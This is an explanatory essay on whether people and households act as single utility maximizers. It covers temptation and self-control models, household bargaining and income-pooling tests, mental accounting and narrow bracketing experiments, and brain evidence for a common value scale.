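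For the desserts, let u be the total and v be 0.4 times the present pleasure. A menu with only fruit is worth 7.8 − 0.8 = 7. A menu with fruit and cake is worth 7.8 − 2 = 5.8, and one with only cake is worth 7 − 2 = 5. The person would choose fruit from either menu that offers it, but would rather not have cake in the house because resisting it reduces the menu's value by 1.2. One of the theory's axioms, set betweenness, requires the combination of two menus to be no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. The others include completeness, transitivity and a version of Independence for menus.

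Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, show that open conflict can produce the same ranking of menus as Gul and Pesendorfer's theory. In their model, a person has a Planner, who wants the highest u + v, and a Doer, who wants the highest v. The two spend resources to compete for control, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The Doer would gain 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 from cake over fruit, and the Planner would gain 7.8 − 7 = 0.8 from fruit over cake. In equilibrium, their chances of winning are proportional to these gains, so the Doer wins 60% of the time. The day before, the person expects a u of 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.8 from a menu with both desserts, which is the menu's value in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory.

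At dinner, Gul and Pesendorfer's person always eats the fruit, while Bénabou and Pycia's eats cake three times out of five. If we watched only what the person bought the day before, we couldn't tell which model was right. The single function the models share ranks menus in advance, and doesn't imply that the person has a stable preference between desserts. In Bénabou and Pycia's model, a strong cue, such as the smell of the cake, can also raise the Doer's chances without changing the menu. Bénabou and Pycia conjecture that similar results hold for choices over many periods.

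The match also leaves out the effort the Planner and the Doer put into competing with each other. With these desserts, the Planner's effort is 0.19 and the Doer's is 0.29, but the person's ranking of menus depends only on which dessert they are likely to eat. If the person also cared about the effort, a menu with both desserts would be worth less than 5.8 and the equivalence would no longer hold.

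## Tests of the single-utility model on households

Economists have tested the single-utility model on households more often than on any other composite agent, because surveys record what each member earns and what the household buys. In most of these tests, couples don't behave as a single utility maximizer, though their choices often look like the result of efficient agreements.

### Two models of a couple

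The unitary model treats a couple as one agent with a single utility function and a shared budget. The collective model, which the economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed in 1988, assumes only that the couple's choices are efficient. If Alice and Bob are the couple, they maximize

w u_A + (1 − w) u_B,

where w is Alice's weight. It may depend on prices, on each spouse's income and on anything else that affects their bargaining positions, such as divorce law. If w never changes, the collective model reduces to the unitary one.

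Ordinary shopping involves no lotteries, so a couple that passes a test based on its purchases has shown at most a consistent ranking of baskets of goods, which is level 2.

### Does it matter who receives the money?

Under the unitary model, only a couple's total income affects what they buy, a property economists call income pooling. It may not hold for a couple that bargains. Suppose Alice earns 30 a week and Bob earns 70, each values money at its face value, and each would lose half of their own income if they stopped cooperating. Their disagreement point is then 15 for Alice and 35 for Bob. Cooperation gains them another 50 in total, which the Nash rule splits equally, so Alice gets 40 and Bob gets 60. If the government moves 20 of income from Bob to Alice, the disagreement point becomes 25 each and they get 50 each. Both deals are efficient and total income is the same, but Alice now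 has more to spend.

Comparing couples in which the wife earns more with couples in which she earns less is not a reliable test of pooling, because a couple's tastes may affect both her earnings and their spending. For example, she may earn more because they like restaurant meals and dislike housework. Economists have therefore often used income from sources other than work. Pollak, writing on what determines bargaining power in marriage, thinks this income has received more attention than its small place in family budgets warrants. It has problems too, since savings reflect past work and decisions.

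Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, studied a change in income that couples hadn't chosen. In the late 1970s, Britain replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a child benefit paid to mothers. This moved a substantial sum from husbands to wives. Lundberg and colleagues used the Family Expenditure Survey to compare spending before and after the change. They concentrated on clothing because a survey can separate men's, women's and children's clothes, but can't separate food by who ate it. Spending on women's and children's clothes rose relative to spending on men's, which is strong evidence against pooling.

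Fashions and women's wages also changed in those years, so comparing dates alone can't isolate the effect of the benefit. In *Out of the Wallet and into the Purse*, Ward-Batts examined many more goods and found shifts in spending on men's clothing, children's clothing and men's tobacco that suggest children gained at men's expense. In the version published in 2008, she found no similar shifts among married couples without children, who didn't receive the benefit, which makes a general change in fashion a much weaker explanation. Parents might also have spent more on children because the payment was now called "child benefit", but the name doesn't explain why they bought more women's clothes.

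More recent evidence is mixed. In *Gender-Specific Economic Shocks and Household Bargaining Power*, Gihleb, Giuntella and Morag (2026) studied two changes in labour demand. Industrial robots worsened men's economic position relative to women's, and households exposed to them shifted spending towards products that single women usually buy. Fracking raised demand for young, less skilled men, but the evidence that spending then shifted towards products that single men usually buy was less robust. Neither change significantly altered total spending on children's products. In *Women's Power in the Household*, a review of research from low- and middle-income countries, Jayachandran and Voena (2025) report mixed results from cash transfers aimed at women, and clearer effects from giving women control of their own earnings or stronger divorce rights.

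### Are responses to prices symmetric?

The other main test uses prices. Suppose the price of tea rises by a penny per gram and the household receives just enough money to afford its old basket. It will probably buy more coffee. Under the unitary model, the number of extra grams of coffee it buys must equal the number of extra grams of tea it would buy if the price of coffee rose by a penny per gram instead, with the same kind of compensation.

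To see why, let e be the least the household can spend and still be as well off as it is now. Raising the price of tea by a penny a gram raises e by about a penny for every gram the household buys, so the amount of tea it buys is the derivative of e with respect to tea's price. Differentiating again with respect to coffee's price gives the effect of coffee's price on the amount of tea. The effect of tea's price on the amount of coffee comes from taking the same two derivatives in the opposite order, which gives the same number.

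For a bargaining couple, a price change can also shift the weights. Suppose that with fixed weights each price rise would add 3 grams to purchases of the other drink. Alice prefers tea and Bob prefers coffee, and a small shift in weight towards Alice adds 2 grams of tea and removes 1 gram of coffee. Dearer coffee would make life alone worse for Bob, so it shifts the weight towards Alice by that small amount. Dearer tea shifts it back towards Bob by the same amount. The couple's responses are then:

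Extra tea when coffee's price rises: 3 + 2 = 5 grams

Extra coffee when tea's price rises: 3 + 1 = 4 grams

Symmetry fails, although the couple never wastes anything.

The collective model still restricts how symmetry can fail. Two spouses have only one weight to shift between them, so every price change that affects their bargaining moves purchases in the same proportions, such as 2 grams of tea for every gram of coffee in the opposite direction. If Sᵢⱼ is the effect of the price of good j on purchases of good i, then

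Sᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ + rᵢvⱼ.

Here σᵢⱼ is the response with fixed weights, which is symmetric; rᵢ is the effect of Alice's weight on purchases of good i; and vⱼ is the effect of price j on her weight. Multiplying each rᵢ by each vⱼ gives a table of numbers with rank one.

Economists can't observe the weight, but they can test the pattern without it. Let Dᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ − Sⱼᵢ be the size of each failure of symmetry. The unitary model requires every D to be zero. The collective model with two members requires only that, for any four goods,

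D₁₂D₃₄ − D₁₃D₂₄ + D₁₄D₂₃ = 0.

This is a real test only if the household buys at least five kinds of goods, because with four the budget constraint alone makes the equation true.

In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998), Browning and Chiappori derived this kind of condition and tested it on Canadian surveys of household spending. They couldn't reject symmetry for people living alone. For couples, they rejected symmetry and income pooling but couldn't reject any of the collective model's restrictions. Couples therefore seemed to make efficient deals without having a single utility function.

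The main objection is that these surveys combine many households, whose average purchases can break symmetry even if every household is unitary. For example, households that buy a lot of tea may spend extra income differently from households that buy a lot of coffee. Browning and Chiappori also had to combine people living alone, and that group passed the test, which helps answer the objection. But couples may differ from one another in more ways than single people do, so this result doesn't fully answer it.

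Some households do not use their resources efficiently. Christopher Udry found that farming households in Burkina Faso used inputs less intensively on women's plots than on similar plots farmed by men. Such a household could grow more in total by moving some inputs to the women's plots, so it is not on the Pareto frontier. Even the collective model, which assumes Pareto efficiency, doesn't describe it.

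### Do couples keep their original weights?

A couple could violate income pooling when they marry and still maximize a single utility function afterwards. For example, Alice's higher income at the time of the wedding might give her a weight of 0.6 in that function for life. Economists test for this by following couples over time and checking whether unexpected news changes the weights.

Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, was the first to test whether couples commit to future allocations. If a couple commits fully, its weights stay fixed, which restricts how its spending can change from one period to the next. Using the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, he strongly rejected full commitment.

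Lise and Yamada (2019), in *Household Sharing and Commitment*, used Japanese data on each spouse's private spending and use of time. Differences in the wages that spouses could expect when they married strongly affected how they shared consumption and time. Their 2014 working paper reports that unexpected changes in relative wages during the marriage also affected the wife's weight, but about half as strongly, and that only large changes had a statistically significant effect. They interpret this as full insurance against small shocks and renegotiation after large ones. This pattern fits limited commitment, in which a couple keeps its deal until one spouse would be better off leaving. However, small effects are also harder to detect, which weakens this evidence.

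A change in the weights doesn't show whether the couple has a weak deal or no lasting deal at all. *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply* (Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by testing whether old news still matters. A spouse whose weight rises gets more leisure and so works fewer hours. The models predict the following effects on Bob's hours, after accounting for the couple's income and wealth.

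| Unexpected event | Full commitment | No commitment | Limited commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets a raise now | no effect | Bob works more | Bob works more |
| Alice got a raise last period | no effect | no effect | Bob works more |
| Bob got a raise last period | no effect | no effect | Bob works less |

A raise for Bob now is no use for the test, because it also changes what he earns for an extra hour of work.

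Theloudis and colleagues applied the test to data on American couples from 1999 to 2019, using 8,513 observations of changes in hours worked. They rejected both full commitment and no commitment, and most of the significant effects had the signs that limited commitment predicts. A raise for one spouse tended to reduce that spouse's later hours and increase the other's. If the household had worked less only because it was richer, both spouses would have tended to cut their hours.

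The average conceals large differences between couples, and many couples' weights appeared not to respond to wages at all. The estimates also suggest that if an American spouse's weight had been 1% higher two years ago, it would now be only about 0.015% higher. This is puzzling because the simplest limited-commitment model predicts an increase much closer to 1%.

*Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (Chiappori, Theloudis and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 39,804 households in 15 European countries. Earlier tests could support limited commitment only by ruling out the alternatives. The new test can also reject limited commitment, if a raise appears to weaken the bargaining position of the spouse who receives it. Chiappori and colleagues rejected both full commitment and no commitment in eleven countries and did not reject limited commitment in any, though Greece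 was a marginal case.

In each of those eleven countries, a past raise significantly reduced the recipient's own hours for husbands, wives or both, and it never significantly increased them. The effect of a partner's past raise is less clear. It significantly increased one spouse's hours in each of Austria, Cyprus and Hungary, but reduced husbands' hours in France. The partner's effect matters because a past raise could make someone work less just by making the household richer. The survey doesn't record wealth, so the researchers had to adjust for it using an estimate based on interest, dividends and other capital income. The European results therefore count strongly against fixed weights only if this adjustment works well.

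Both of these labour studies follow two-earner couples who stay together for at least three rounds of the survey. They leave out couples who separate sooner, the clearest cases of a failed agreement between partners.

### What it means when a couple passes

In Bulgaria, Cyprus, Slovakia and the United Kingdom, Chiappori and colleagues couldn't reject either full commitment or no commitment, so these data are too imprecise to distinguish a lifelong deal from continual renegotiation. Theloudis and colleagues note that errors in reported wages and hours push the estimated effects towards zero. This makes full commitment harder to reject, because it predicts zero effects.

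Even with perfect data, this test couldn't distinguish the unitary model from full commitment, because it detects only changes in the weights, and the weights are constant in both models. This limitation hardly matters to the question of whether the household acts as one maximizer from then on.

A more serious problem is that couples can pass the income-pooling test without making any deal. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 10 to spend. Each decides separately how much to pay towards heating and spends the rest privately, and each values x of private spending and h of heating at ln x + ln h. Each pays 3⅓, which buys 6⅔ of heating and leaves each of them 6⅔. If 2 of Bob's income moves to Alice, she pays 5⅓ and he pays 1⅓, so heating and each spouse's private spending stay the same. The couple passes the test even though nobody is maximizing anything on its behalf, and both would be better off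 paying 5 each and having 10 of heating. Small transfers don't change what the couple buys because each spouse adjusts to the other's contribution.

Flexible models can also fit almost anything if there are few observations per household. In *Consume now or later?*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) asked whether households seem inconsistent over time because their members are inconsistent or because consistent members with different preferences share decisions. Allowing limited differences in patience within the household explained the choices of 98.4% of their sample. This agrees with Jackson and Yariv's result that combining consistent people can produce present bias, but the panel was short, so each household had few chances to contradict the model.

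### From spouses to subagents

Some of these methods depend on facts about spouses that have no clear counterpart in a single mind. Alice has her own wage, and researchers can learn about her tastes by studying women who live alone. Worker and Rester receive no separate wages, and nobody can observe Rester living by itself. Alice can also leave Bob, which gives her a disagreement point and limits what he can ask of her. A subagent can't leave, although it may break the deal if it loses a bargain.

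The burden of proof also differs between couples and single people. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, note that one can object to the unitary model on principle, because economic theory normally starts from individuals. Nobody doubts that a couple consists of two individuals with preferences, but whether one person contains subagents is part of what we want to find out.

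The price test uses only what the whole household buys. It doesn't require separate incomes or a chance to leave, so researchers can apply it to one person, as Browning and Chiappori in effect did. If the subagents in one mind bargained as spouses do, with weights that shifted with prices, people living alone should have failed the symmetry test, as couples did. They passed, which is some evidence that a single person's ordinary spending follows one utility function. The evidence isn't decisive, because price changes may have little effect on the balance between a person's subagents, and yearly spending on broad groups of goods can hide conflicts that last an evening.

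In principle, an experimenter could use the same test to count subagents. Each additional member with separate preferences adds one more weight that can shift, which permits a more complicated failure of symmetry. Testing for three subagents would require choices over at least seven goods, because with fewer the three-member model would fit any pattern of asymmetry.

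## Mental accounts and narrow framing as internal budgets

People living alone passed the price test, but many of them handle money in a way that seems odd for a single utility maximizer. They label money by where it came from or what it is for, such as rent, food or going out. They give each label a limit and resist moving money between labels, even when a transfer would help them. The economist Richard Thaler described this habit, called mental accounting, in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice* (1985).

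A mental account resembles a deal between subagents. If Saver and Spender agree to spend up to $100 a month on entertainment, Spender gets some fun and Saver knows the limit. But an agent with only one goal might also keep accounts, if thinking about all its spending at once is too much trouble.

### Why labels shouldn't matter to a single maximizer

Suppose someone has $400 a month for groceries and entertainment, and spending g on groceries and e on entertainment gives a utility of

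3 ln g + ln e.

As with Worker and Rester's ten hours, the best division follows the weights, here 3 to 1, so $300 goes to groceries and $100 to entertainment. The source of the $400 doesn't affect the calculation. If another $20 arrives, the best division becomes $315 and $105, whether the $20 is cash, a supermarket refund or a theatre voucher. The person can use the voucher for a play they would have seen anyway and move $15 of their own entertainment money to groceries.

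Economists call money fungible when one dollar can stand in for another. Someone who spends the whole voucher on extra theatre but the whole refund on extra food chooses different baskets from the same affordable options. No single ranking of baskets explains both choices, so this person fails level 2.

Treating a play paid for with a voucher and one paid for with cash as different outcomes would help only if the person cared how they paid. If the theatre lost its records and nobody could tell which ticket the voucher had paid for, the person would presumably enjoy the play just as much. The label then affects what the person buys even though they don't care about it for its own sake.

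### Budgets as incomplete deals

Now suppose friends come to stay and make entertainment twice as valuable, so that utility is 3 ln g + 2 ln e. The best division is then $240 for groceries and $160 for entertainment. Someone who keeps to the old limits could gain by moving money to entertainment, where another dollar would add about 2/100 to utility, while the last dollar of groceries adds only about 3/300. A complete deal would have included a rule for visits. A fixed monthly limit has no such rule, so the person either keeps to it and forgoes that gain or breaks it and weakens it for next month.

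In *Mental Budgeting and Consumer Decisions* (1996), Heath and Soll argue that real budgets go wrong in this way. People can't anticipate every opportunity to spend, so they earmark too much for some categories and too little for others. Their three studies suggest that people do set budgets and sometimes buy less than they would like as a result. A purchase also had a larger effect on later spending when it was more typical of its category, as one would expect if people were keeping track. If budgets are deals, this finding also suggests a gap in enforcement when a purchase is less typical of its category. A theatre ticket clearly counts against the entertainment budget, but Spender may get away with a cookery class by calling it education.

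Limits may also weaken with time. Choe and Kan studied budgets for single items using existing data, a field experiment and laboratory experiments. People who set a budget far in advance were more likely to overspend it. Choe and Kan suggest that people get used to the idea of spending the budgeted amount, so spending it hurts less by the time they buy than it would have when they set the budget. An arbiter that relied on this discomfort as its penalty would weaken between the deal and the purchase.

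Koch and Nafziger (2016), in *Goals and bracketing under mental accounting*, offer a reason why someone would choose many small budgets over one large one. In their theory, people set goals to control themselves, and falling short of a goal is painful. A broad goal protects against bad luck, since a good result in one task can make up for a bad one in another. But the person can also use that offsetting as an excuse to slack off.

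Suppose Worker and Rester agree on 35 pages of writing a week. Rester can take Monday off, leaving all 35 pages for the other six days, and make the same argument again on Tuesday. If they agree on five pages a day instead, taking Monday off breaks the agreement that same day. But a day of illness also breaks it, even if the person could easily catch up. Narrow accounts therefore make sense for a composite agent when preventing excuses matters more than allowing for bad luck.

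Koch and Nafziger tested the idea online in *Motivational Goal Bracketing*. Some participants set a separate goal for each day of a week's work, and others set one goal for the whole week. Those with daily goals aimed for more in total and worked harder as a result. The experimenters also tried backing up the goals by requiring a minimum amount of work each day to get people started. Average performance then fell because many people dropped out. Outside enforcement can therefore make a deal less effective if people are free to abandon it, as limited commitment would lead one to expect.

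People differ a lot in how finely they divide their money. Zhang, Sussman and colleagues found in *How Consumers Budget* that some people separate only necessities from everything else, while others have categories for internet, water and gas bills. This suggests a stricter test of mental accounting than economists usually apply. A person with one account for all necessities should treat food money and petrol money as interchangeable, and only a person who separates them should resist moving money between them.

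### Petrol grades and food benefits

Much of the early evidence on mental accounting came from asking people what they would do in imaginary situations. Li and Feldman repeated 17 of these problems, taken from a 1999 review by Thaler, with 1,007 Americans recruited online and found support for 12. Peer Community in Registered Reports (2025), which reviews study plans before researchers collect their data, accepted the replication. But people may respect a label when answering a hypothetical question and ignore it when they shop, so records of what they bought are more informative.

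Hastings and Shapiro (2013), in *Fungibility and Consumer Choice*, used the fact that petrol comes in several grades whose prices tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a driver buys 50 gallons a month, and premium costs 20 cents a gallon more than regular. If both grades go up by a dollar a gallon, premium still costs an extra $10 a month. For a single maximizer, the only change is being $50 a month poorer. Drivers should therefore switch to regular about as often as they would if their income fell by $600 a year, and most households would hardly switch at all.

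Hastings and Shapiro followed individual households' purchases at a large grocery chain, from January 2006 to March 2009 according to Farm and Dairy's *Study on gas prices*. When petrol prices rose, households switched to lower grades far more than the loss of income could explain. The 2008 price spike would have had to reduce household incomes by almost $100,000 to cause as much switching through income alone, according to the study as quoted by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The *Online Appendix* (2013) adds that the gap between premium and regular tended to shrink when prices rose, which makes the switch harder to explain because premium was becoming relatively cheaper.

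A petrol budget would explain why households switch to regular when prices rise. A driver who has budgeted $150 a month for petrol and now faces a bill of $200 may care more about saving $10 by switching to regular than about saving $10 on rent. However, the correlation between the price of regular and buying regular was positive for 59% of households, and chance alone would make it positive for about half. Hastings and Shapiro also compared three psychological models of the switch, so a budget is not the only possible explanation.

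Food benefits provide a more direct test. The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, pays benefits on a card that buys only groceries. Suppose a household spends $400 a month on food and receives $200 a month on the card. The card can cover half its food, which frees $200 of its own cash for anything else. For this household the card is as good as cash, so an extra $100 in benefits should raise food spending as much as an extra $100 in wages.

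Hastings and Shapiro's *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (2018) compared the effects of SNAP benefits and cash on food spending, using a retailer's detailed transaction records and three ways of isolating the effect of benefits. Each extra dollar of benefits raised spending on eligible food by 50 to 60 cents, while an extra dollar of cash raised it by much less. The difference remained for households whose benefits were smaller than their food spending, so the rule that benefits can only buy eligible food can't explain it. Hastings and Shapiro rejected the hypothesis that households treat benefits and cash as interchangeable (fungibility) and found that a model with mental accounting could match the facts. Digital Government Hub's *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?* summarizes a later study of emergency SNAP payments during the pandemic, which also found that households spent about half of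 each extra dollar on food.

This is good evidence against a single ranking of baskets, but it comes from households, where the card may also change who controls the money. If the spouse who buys the food holds the card, higher benefits could strengthen that spouse's position, much as Britain's child benefit seems to have strengthened mothers'. Repeating the comparison for people who live alone would remove this possibility.

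People also move money between mental accounts. When petrol prices dropped sharply in 2014, some consumers gained much more than others. Gelman, Gorodnichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Response of Consumer Spending to Changes in Gasoline Prices*, used these differences to estimate how people respond to a lasting gain in income. On average, consumers spent about a dollar more for every dollar gained. A single maximizer who expected low prices to last would do roughly the same. So a person may choose a grade of petrol as if petrol money were separate and still spend the savings on other things. We can therefore infer little from a failure of fungibility in one choice about how large the failure is across the whole budget.

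### A pair of choices

Mental accounting separates kinds of spending. People can also separate individual decisions, judging each as if the others didn't exist. Economists call this narrow framing or narrow bracketing, as opposed to broad bracketing, which means considering the decisions together.

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to look at two choices together and then make both. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Ellis and Freeman report that 73% of the participants took the sure gain and also gambled to avoid the sure loss.

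The two choices allow four combinations. The last column gives the utility of the total, calculated with one function: √x for a gain of x and −√x for a loss of x.

| Combination | Total result | Expected utility of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, sure loss | lose $510 for certain | −22.6 |
| Sure gain, risky loss | 25%: gain $240; 75%: lose $760 | −16.8 |
| Risky gain, sure loss | 25%: gain $250; 75%: lose $750 | −16.6 |
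| Risky gain, risky loss | 6.25%: gain $1,000; 37.5%: nothing; 56.25%: lose $1,000 | −15.8 |

The popular combination is the sure gain with the risky loss. The opposite combination has the same odds and leaves the person $10 better off in either outcome, so nobody who wants more money can prefer the popular one, however cautious or reckless they are. When Tversky and Kahneman presented each combination as a single lottery, with the totals already added up, everyone chose the better one.

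The single function in the table produces this pattern if the person applies it to each choice alone. The sure $240 is worth √240 = 15.5 and the gamble on $1,000 is worth 0.25 × √1,000 = 7.9, so the person takes the sure gain. The sure loss is worth −27.4 and the risky loss −23.7, so the person gambles. The pattern therefore doesn't require a cautious subagent for gains and a bold one for losses, with no arbiter to compare their choices.

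Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that this danger is almost universal. For nearly any attitude to risk, a person who brackets narrowly will choose a combination that is worse than another at the same odds in some simple pair of independent choices. The exception is constant absolute risk aversion, under which a person's view of a gamble doesn't depend on how much money they have. A utility function of this kind is u(x) = −e^(−rx), with r above zero. If X and Y are the independent results of the two choices, then

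E[u(X + Y)] = −E[e^(−rX)] × E[e^(−rY)].

Each choice affects only one of the two factors, so the best option for each choice alone is also best for the total. Parts of an agent that share this attitude to risk could therefore decide independent gambles separately and still act as one maximizer, without a deal or an arbiter.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also repeated Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with real stakes. In their version, 28% of participants chose the worse combination, well below the original 73%, but only 11% chose the combination that beats it. More people made the mistake when the money was imaginary. According to Ellis and Freeman, the survey answers best fitted a model in which 89% of people bracket narrowly and the rest bracket broadly.

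### How individual people bracket

These experiments can show that someone fails to bracket broadly, but not that they bracket narrowly, because other kinds of confusion might produce the same answers. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed an experiment that could rule out either broad or narrow bracketing.

Participants made five decisions, each with one or two parts, and were paid based on the total across all parts of one decision picked at random. One experiment resembled a trip to two shops by someone who needs equal numbers of apples and oranges. In one shop the budget buys eight apples or four oranges, and in the other it buys four apples or eight oranges, with mixtures in between. A broad bracketer spends everything on apples in the first shop and everything on oranges in the second, and ends up with eight of each. A narrow bracketer who seeks equal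 numbers in each shop buys 2⅔ of each twice, and ends up with 5⅓ of each.

Ellis and Freeman could test both descriptions without knowing people's preferences. A narrow bracketer must choose the same thing from a shop whether or not there is a second shop. A broad bracketer's choices may vary from shop to shop, but the combined purchases must follow one ranking. The three experiments involved dividing money between risky assets, dividing money between two strangers, and shopping for imaginary goods with cash values set by the experimenters.

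Depending on the experiment, 40% to 43% of participants fitted narrow bracketing and 0% to 16% fitted broad bracketing. About half fitted neither exactly. Ellis and Freeman then matched each person to the closest description, adjusting for how easily each description could fit by chance. By this measure, 74% were narrow bracketers and 13% were broad bracketers. In the shopping experiment, narrow bracketers earned $1.34 less than broad bracketers from the two-part decisions.

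They also tested an intermediate description, in which a person who has chosen y in one part chooses x in the other to maximize

α u(x) + (1 − α) u(x + y).

α ranges from 0, where the person considers only the total, to 1, where the person considers only the part in hand. An arbiter that considered the total in each choice but gave it too little weight might produce a value in between. Only 6% of participants were best fitted by such a value. People seem mostly to either consider the total fully or ignore it, at least in choices this simple.

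Someone who misjudges how a person brackets decisions can also misread what that person wants. In the experiment with strangers, both narrow and broad bracketers were aiming for equality, but the average division of $16 in one part, $6.80 and $9.20, suggested only a moderate concern for it. The narrow bracketers split the $16 almost evenly, at $7.75 and $8.25. The broad bracketers gave one stranger $14 and the other $2, but in the other part they gave the first stranger nothing and the second $12, so each received $14 in total. Measuring a composite agent's weights from one decision carries the same risk, because a decision that looks biased may be part of a fair overall division.

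### Explanations without subagents

Kőszegi and Matějka (2020), in *Choice Simplification*, derive budgets from the effort that attention requires. Their agent has a single goal, but tastes, prices and opportunities keep changing. Tracking them all is hard, so the agent attends to the few things that matter most.

What matters most to the agent's decision depends on whether the goods are substitutes or complements. A cinema ticket and a concert ticket are substitutes because each makes the other less necessary, so the agent can fix a total for entertainment and think only about which event is better value this week. Coffee and milk are complements because one is little use without the other. The 2018 draft *An Attention-Based Theory of Mental Accounting* predicts that the agent may fix the mixture of such goods without thinking about it. In both cases, no subagent needs restraining, and the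 agent makes no transfer because it hasn't considered one.

*A Theory of Narrow Thinking* (Lian, 2021) traces budget-like behaviour to the information people have in mind when they make each decision. When people buy food, they know the price of food but may not have the price of petrol in mind, and the reverse holds at the petrol station. If petrol goes up, a person at the pump can't rely on spending less at the supermarket later, because they may not have the petrol price in mind by then. More of the adjustment has to happen at the pump, perhaps by choosing a cheaper grade. The person therefore acts as if they had a petrol budget, even though they never set one.

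Lian's 2018 draft describes a person as a collection of selves that share a goal but each make one decision with their own information. If these selves knew everything the others knew, they would have nothing left to disagree about, so they need a way to share information rather than an arbiter to enforce decisions. John and David, by contrast, would still disagree about anchovy even if each knew everything the other knew.

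Giving people the missing information is one way to separate these explanations from deals. The mistake in Tversky and Kahneman's problem disappeared once people saw the totals, which suggests that no subagent was defending its share. But information doesn't always help as much. In online versions of their experiments, Ellis and Freeman encouraged people to examine both parts of each decision. More people did, but broad bracketing hardly increased. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen enough to bracket broadly. A similar share in another version used a calculator to value combinations that were possible only across both parts. These people had information about the whole, so they probably lacked the idea of combining the parts, or confidence that it was worth doing.

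In *Correlates of Narrow Bracketing* (2019), Koch and Nafziger compared different kinds of narrow bracketing in the same people. They found that mental budgets and narrow goals went together and were related to measures of self-control, while other forms of narrow bracketing were distinct from both. The 2016 working paper linked choosing bad combinations of lotteries to low cognitive reflection, a tendency to accept the first answer that comes to mind. These results favour treating budgets as something like deals and the lottery mistakes as errors of calculation. But the evidence is correlational, and people with good self-control may be more likely to keep a budget simply because they are more organized.

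The goods that people budget for would be better evidence of which account is right. If attention explains budgets, people should have a single budget for buses and trains, which are close substitutes and tempt hardly anyone. If budgets restrain a subagent, people should set a limit for wine even when they regard nothing else as a substitute for it. The two accounts also differ about transfers. Saver has no reason to object when unspent wine money goes into savings, but it should resist moving savings into the wine budget. An agent that is merely inattentive should neglect both transfers equally.

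An experimenter could also offer people a choice between a reminder that shows all their spending in one place and a payment card that declines purchases over a limit they set in advance. The reminder would give Lian's agent information it lacks and save Kőszegi and Matějka's agent some effort. Neither agent would pay for the card, because each would want to move the money if it noticed a good reason to. Saver would pay for the card, though on the night Spender would pay to get around its limit.

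## Value signals in the brain as a common scale

Many neuroscientists think that the brain converts unlike goods, such as food, money and safety, into amounts of a single quantity, then picks the option with the most of it. They call this quantity value, or a common currency. Neuroscientists have looked for it directly in the brain because what a person buys can't show whether the brain compares everything on one scale or has separate rules for separate kinds of choice.

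A brain that traded off 20 kinds of goods pair by pair would need 190 exchange rates. With a common scale, it would need only 20 values, and if one food stopped being nourishing, it could change one value instead of 19 rates. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, calls this kind of reasoning the "How else?" argument. The argument gives a reason to expect a common scale, but a brain might still manage most of its choices without one.

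### Cells that track the value of juice

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts. A monkey that prefers one juice will still take the other if offered enough of it, and the amounts at which it chooses each equally often give its exchange rate. In one session, a unit of the preferred juice was worth 4.1 units of the other. While the monkeys chose, the experimenters recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes.

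Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, report that three types of cell explained the recordings better than the many alternatives they tested. Offer value cells tracked the value of one particular juice on offer. Chosen value cells tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey took, and taste cells tracked which juice that was. The cells' responses did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right. If the exchange rate is 4.1, a chosen value cell should respond about equally to one unit of the preferred juice and to four of the other, as a common scale requires. But Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, stress that most neurons in this area show no relation to value.

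Later experiments added probability, delay and physical effort to the offers. In one experiment that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and cells in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the value of the juice and picture together. In rodents, however, one group of cells responded to the amount of food and another to the delay, which suggests two scales.

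*The root of all value* (Levy and Glimcher, 2012), a meta-analysis of human brain-imaging studies, suggests that the main area representing value on a common scale is part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes. Sripada also cites a 2013 meta-analysis by Bartra, McGuire and Kable. He argues that this part of the prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, which lies deeper in the brain, respond more strongly to better prospects, whether these involve food, money or attractive faces.

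*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which disputes the idea of a common currency, describes an imaging experiment in which activity in the prefrontal area tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) had people choose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard. A program trained to read value from brain activity in the visual trials could also read it in the spoken ones, and vice versa.

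Imaging studies often find value signals closer to the midline than recordings from cells in monkeys do. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai warn that activity near the midline may partly reflect bodily responses to a reward.

### What a common scale would settle

An arbiter can't add Worker's utility to Rester's until both are in the same units, so a weighted sum needs a common scale. But other rules also put options on a common scale. For example, an arbiter that follows the Nash rule scores each option by the product of the subagents' expected gains. A brain cell that tracked this score would look like a value cell, although the agent would still violate Independence.

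The juice experiments also don't identify any subagents. A monkey that likes one juice 4.1 times as much as another may have only one goal. To find a weighted sum, an experimenter would have to know what each subagent wanted, offer something that pleased two of them at once, and check whether their contributions added up.

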